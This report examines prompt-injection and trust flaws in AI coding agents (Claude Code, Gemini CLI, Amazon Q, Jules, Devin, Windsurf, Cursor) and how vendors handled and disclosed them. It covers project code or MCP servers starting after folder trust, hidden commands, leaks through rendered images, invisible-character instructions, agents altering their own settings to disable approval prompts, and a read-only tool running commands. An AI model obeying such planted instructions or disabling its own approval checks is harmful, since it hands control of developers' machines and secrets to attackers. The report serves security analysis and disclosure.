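Coding agents routinely run a project's code. When the online shop's developer asks the agent to run the tests, it runs whatever code the test files contain. If it does the same in a stranger's project, the stranger may get control of the developer's computer. The harness behaves identically both times, so whether it has a flaw also depends on whether the user agreed and what they thought they were agreeing to.

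Vendors leave it to the user to decide what to trust. According to *TrustFall*, a report on four coding agents by the security company Adversa AI, Anthropic holds that someone who answers "Yes, I trust this folder" consents to the project's whole configuration. By the same reasoning, someone who turns off permission prompts accepts the result. GitHub's Michael Stepankin also relied on the user's attention, writing that "we need to carefully monitor the actions performed by the model", The Stack reported. The vendors have a practical case, because teams share settings through their repositories and an agent that ignored those settings would be less useful.

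Researchers reply that security cannot depend so heavily on a question people answer by habit. Adversa AI compares folder trust to a gate that developers click through dozens of times a week. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which supports the comparison. In *Agentic ProbLLMs*, Rehberger accuses the industry of shifting responsibility to users and warns of a "normalization of deviance", in which people come to see an unsafe practice as normal.

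### Opening a stranger's code only to read it

Suppose the shop's developer finds a stranger's library for formatting receipts and opens it in a coding agent to ask how it works, without intending to run the library.

A developer may open a project to find out whether it is trustworthy, but has to tell the tool whether to trust it first. Vendors would advise refusing trust and reading the code some other way, such as on GitHub's website. A restricted mode for reading, like the one Gemini CLI offers to users who have turned on folder trust, largely avoids the need to choose first.

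Several reported flaws could have affected this developer:

| What could happen | What the developer had agreed to | How the vendor treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code ran project code before asking about trust | Nothing | Fixed, with a CVE |
| Gemini CLI hid a harmful command behind a harmless one | The harmless command | Fixed |
| Amazon Q ran a harmful command that it classed as read-only | A question about a file | Fixed, without a CVE |
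| Claude Code started a project's MCP server after the user trusted the folder | Trusting the folder | Intended behaviour |

The security company Tracebit found the Gemini CLI flaw within two days of the tool's release on 25 June 2025. SecurityBrief Asia reported that the flaw endangered people inspecting untrusted code. Google changed the tool to show every command and require approval for anything suspicious. Google also told ITPro, in *A flaw in Google's new Gemini CLI tool*, that its security model centred on "robust, multi-layered sandboxing", although users had to turn the sandbox on themselves.

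Neither the vendors' position nor the researchers' works for every row of the table. In the first three rows, the developer never agreed to what happened, so the vendors' argument that the developer consented does not apply. In the last row, the developer did agree to something, and the dispute is about whether the warning explained it. The researchers' argument for that row is strongest if the warning omits the programs that will start, and weaker if the user ignored a clear warning.

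### How quickly vendors acted in 2025

Researchers commonly give a vendor 90 or 120 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs posts often include the date of the report. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, but several concern chatbots or other kinds of agent, so the total is not a count of flaws in coding agents. The table lists the 14 reports whose dates make it possible to compare vendors' responses.

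| Product and problem | Reported in 2025 | Outcome | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, data leak | 26 May | Fixed 6 June | 11 |
| Amazon Q, command execution | 4 July | Fixed 17 July | 13 |
| Kiro, changes to its own settings | 15 July | Fixed 1 August | 17 |
| Amazon Q, data leak | 5 July | Fixed 29 July | 24 |
| Cursor, data leak | 30 June | Fix released 29 July | 29 |
| Amazon Q, hidden instructions | 5 July | Resolved 8 August | 34 |
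| Copilot, changes to its own settings | 29 June | Fixed 12 August | 44 |
| Jules, remote control | 1 June | No fix date given by 14 August | 74 |
| Jules, data leaks | 21 May | Not entirely fixed by 13 August | 84 |
| Windsurf, two reports | 30 May | Unfixed in late August | About 84 |
| Devin, three reports | 6 April | No fix date given by 6–8 August | 122–124 |

Sourcegraph fixed another three flaws in Amp. Rehberger gives no exact dates for these fixes but describes them as quick, including in *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* on Embrace The Red. Counting these three, vendors had fixed 10 of 17 reported problems by the time Rehberger published them. The seven fixes with exact dates took a median of 24 days.

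All seven unfixed problems were in Jules, Windsurf and Devin. Cognition acknowledged the Devin reports within a few days but did not answer Rehberger's later questions, according to Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*. Cognition had promised in *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025) to acknowledge reports within 48 hours and work to resolve valid ones.

Windsurf, which Cognition also owned by October, responded similarly. It acknowledged the reports and then stopped answering, according to Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*. After publication, it told Rehberger that it would work on fixes but gave no date. Rehberger had left some details out of the post because the flaws had not been fixed.

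Other researchers had the same experience with Windsurf. HiddenLayer (2025), a security company, reported a data leak on 1 August and had received no response by 18 September. It published on 17 October. On 5 September, Tenable (2025) suggested an approval step for Windsurf's web-reading tool, as Rehberger had done earlier. Tenable was still asking Windsurf for an update on 9 October, 132 days after Rehberger's report.

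Google classed Rehberger's report on remote control of Jules as an "abuse risk" and closed it on 13 June because the team was already tracking the problem. It did not say when a fix would come, according to Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules* reports that Google then moved Jules out of beta before, as far as Rehberger could tell, it had entirely fixed the data leaks.

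Willison's explanation was that fixing such flaws would have made the tools much less useful. That could explain the open internet access in Jules and Devin, but not the leaks through displayed images, which occurred in all three products whose flaws went unfixed. Rehberger called those leaks easy to fix, and Sourcegraph had quickly fixed one in Amp. The vendors' priorities, or the lack of anyone to handle reports, probably mattered too. Windsurf, for example, had recently lost its chief executive and other senior staff.

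No vendor responded to any of the 17 reports with new documentation alone. Anthropic came close when it responded with a security warning to a leak that Marzouk reported in Claude Code. These timelines come mostly from the researchers, although AWS and Microsoft published matching dates for their own fixes.

On 22 October, Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) described ways to bypass human approval in three popular agents. The security company could not yet name the agents because it was still working with their vendors, so at the end of the month customers could not tell whether their own tool was affected.

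### Fixes that customers did not hear about

AWS fixed its products quickly but was reluctant to call the problems vulnerabilities. It asked Rehberger to wait four weeks before publishing the command-execution flaw in Amazon Q so that it could assign a CVE. Embrace the Red reported that AWS then decided against one, saying that the attack "first requires system compromise". Rehberger did not understand what AWS meant, because the attack began with text in a file that the developer had asked about.

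AWS's *Prompt Injection Issues in Kiro and Q IDE plugins* (2025), published on 7 October, played down the flaw for a different reason, saying that an attack required "intentional access to a malicious file". It did, but a developer meets that condition by opening a stranger's code to read it. The bulletin also reminded customers that they shared responsibility for security.

A CVE matters even after a fix because companies use the CVE catalogue to find machines that still run a vulnerable version. AWS was more forthcoming by June 2026, when it published CVE numbers for two new flaws in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*. One flaw meant that a configuration file in a cloned repository could steal a developer's cloud credentials, according to The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository*. AWS added an approval step before any MCP server could start.

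Vendors also disagreed about which company should fix a problem. Claude models could follow instructions written in invisible characters. As far as Rehberger knew, Anthropic did not intend to change this in the model, which left the work to companies such as AWS that built products on Claude. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* names OpenAI as the only vendor known to have dealt with such characters in its models or API.

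Old components caused a similar dispute. On 12 October 2025, OX Security told Cursor and Windsurf that their editors ran on an outdated version of the browser software Chromium, which had 94 known vulnerabilities. Cursor considered the report out of scope, and Windsurf did not reply. Developers using these editors were exposed regardless of which company wrote the faulty code.

### Trust that outlasts the code

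In February 2026, the security company Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that once a user trusted a folder, that trust also covered every later change to it by any contributor. None of the three treated this as a bug. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* records that Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Google closed the one it received as "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior".

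Cursor had taken a different view of a similar problem in 2025, when it began asking users to approve an MCP server again after any change to its configuration. Asking again after every change to a project would interrupt users too often, because a busy team changes its code all day. Settings that start programs change much less often, so asking again when they change would rarely interrupt users.

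### TrustFall

Adversa AI published TrustFall on 7 May 2026. It found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI could all start MCP servers from a project as soon as the user trusted its folder. In all four, "trust" was the preselected answer, so pressing Enter was enough. The warnings differed:

| Tool | Mentioned MCP servers | Listed them by name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
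| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code showed a better warning, which stated that a project's MCP configuration could run code and let users trust the folder with the project's MCP servers turned off. The October 2025 tool still offered that choice. Version 2.1 replaced the warning with a question about whether the user had created or trusted the project, and a statement that Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". An MCP server can reach files far outside the folder, so Adversa AI argues that users who agreed to this did not give informed consent.

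Anthropic reviewed the report and declined it as outside its threat model. It said the case differed from CVE-2025-59536, in which Claude Code ran project code before the user had answered the trust prompt. In TrustFall the code runs after the user answers, so Anthropic considers the boundary to be working as designed. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there and disputes only what users are told.

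Its best evidence is an inconsistency within Claude Code. If a project tries to turn off permission prompts, Claude Code shows a separate red warning whose preselected answer is to exit. It shows no separate warning if a project approves its own MCP servers, even though those servers start without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different surfaces and that the extra warning is an additional layer of defence. This explains why the protections can differ, but not why users should get less information about the setting that starts programs immediately.

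The argument that the user consented fails in CI, where Claude Code shows no trust prompt. Adversa AI found that Anthropic's standard GitHub job could start a server defined in a pull request. By default, only people with write access could trigger the job, which reduces the danger, but a maintainer might well use it to review a stranger's change.

Adversa AI did not report the issue separately to Google, Cursor and GitHub, because by then it saw the problem as a convention the tools shared rather than one vendor's bug. Its report therefore includes a response from only one vendor, Anthropic. Adversa AI proposes that a project should not be able to approve its own servers, and that users should approve each server by name, with refusal as the default. The company sells AI security services, but readers can judge its argument from the wording of the prompts.

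### NCC Group's dividing line

In July 2026 the security company NCC Group published a white paper by Alex Plaskett on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex running on developers' own machines. Plaskett tried to distinguish vulnerabilities from intended behaviour by looking at earlier flaws and how the vendors responded to them. Mitchell (2026) summarises the result in *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents*.

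Plaskett considers it a vulnerability if any code runs before the user trusts a project, because the user has not yet agreed to anything. After the user trusts the project, the concern is attacks that get past the remaining limits, for example by escaping the sandbox, avoiding a permission prompt or overwriting a sensitive file. Modes that skip approval are an accepted risk because the vendors document them.

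On this basis, Copilot's settings flaw was a vulnerability even in a trusted project, because the user had left approval prompts on and an attacker could turn them off. If the user had chosen to turn them off, a command running without one would not be a flaw. Plaskett also criticises tools that were meant to be read-only but could write files or run commands, which was the problem in Amazon Q.

TrustFall is harder to classify because the program starts only after the user agrees, and the dispute is about how the question was worded. Relying on documentation also gives vendors a lot of influence over what counts as a vulnerability, since they can describe a risk in a manual that the user may never read. The white paper focuses on code execution and doesn't cover data theft, so it doesn't settle how to classify most of the leaks in Devin and Windsurf.

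Plaskett, too, advises vendors not to rely on a model's refusals and to contain the model with operating system controls, file protections and approvals.

### Where researchers could send a report

Some researchers struggled to report a flaw at all. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% of the vendors had no established policy and that disclosure policies lagged behind both research and real incidents. According to Embrace the Red, AWS had a reporting programme in July 2025, but it did not cover the company's AI products until Rehberger asked where to send the Amazon Q flaws.

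Vendors also differed on whether they paid for reports. AWS had no public bug bounty (a programme that pays people for reporting flaws), and OpenHands' *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) offered no money as of 28 October. OpenAI took reports through the bounty platform Bugcrowd. According to SC Media, the security company BeyondTrust used Bugcrowd in December 2025 to report a flaw in Codex that exposed GitHub tokens, and OpenAI made its first fixes within a week.

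Cursor had a private bounty programme, but Mindgard spent seven months trying to get a response to a flaw it had reported. Cursor's security chief eventually explained that an automated step had failed and invited Mindgard into the programme. The flaw was still unfixed when Mindgard published *Cursor 0day* in July 2026. Mindgard told users to open untrusted repositories only in an isolated machine until Cursor fixed it.

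Vendors' responses still differed in August 2026, when researchers presented attacks on agents from three companies at the Black Hat security conference. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic released several patches and assigned a CVE. OpenAI strengthened its workflows and documentation. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and changed how Gemini CLI handles trust when it runs unattended.

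In March 2026, Pwn2Own, a contest where researchers demonstrate new attacks on widely used products, announced a category for coding agents at its Berlin event (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*). Claude Code, Codex and Cursor were among the targets. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) attributes the weaknesses in all three to developer tools with too much power and misplaced trust between agents and users.
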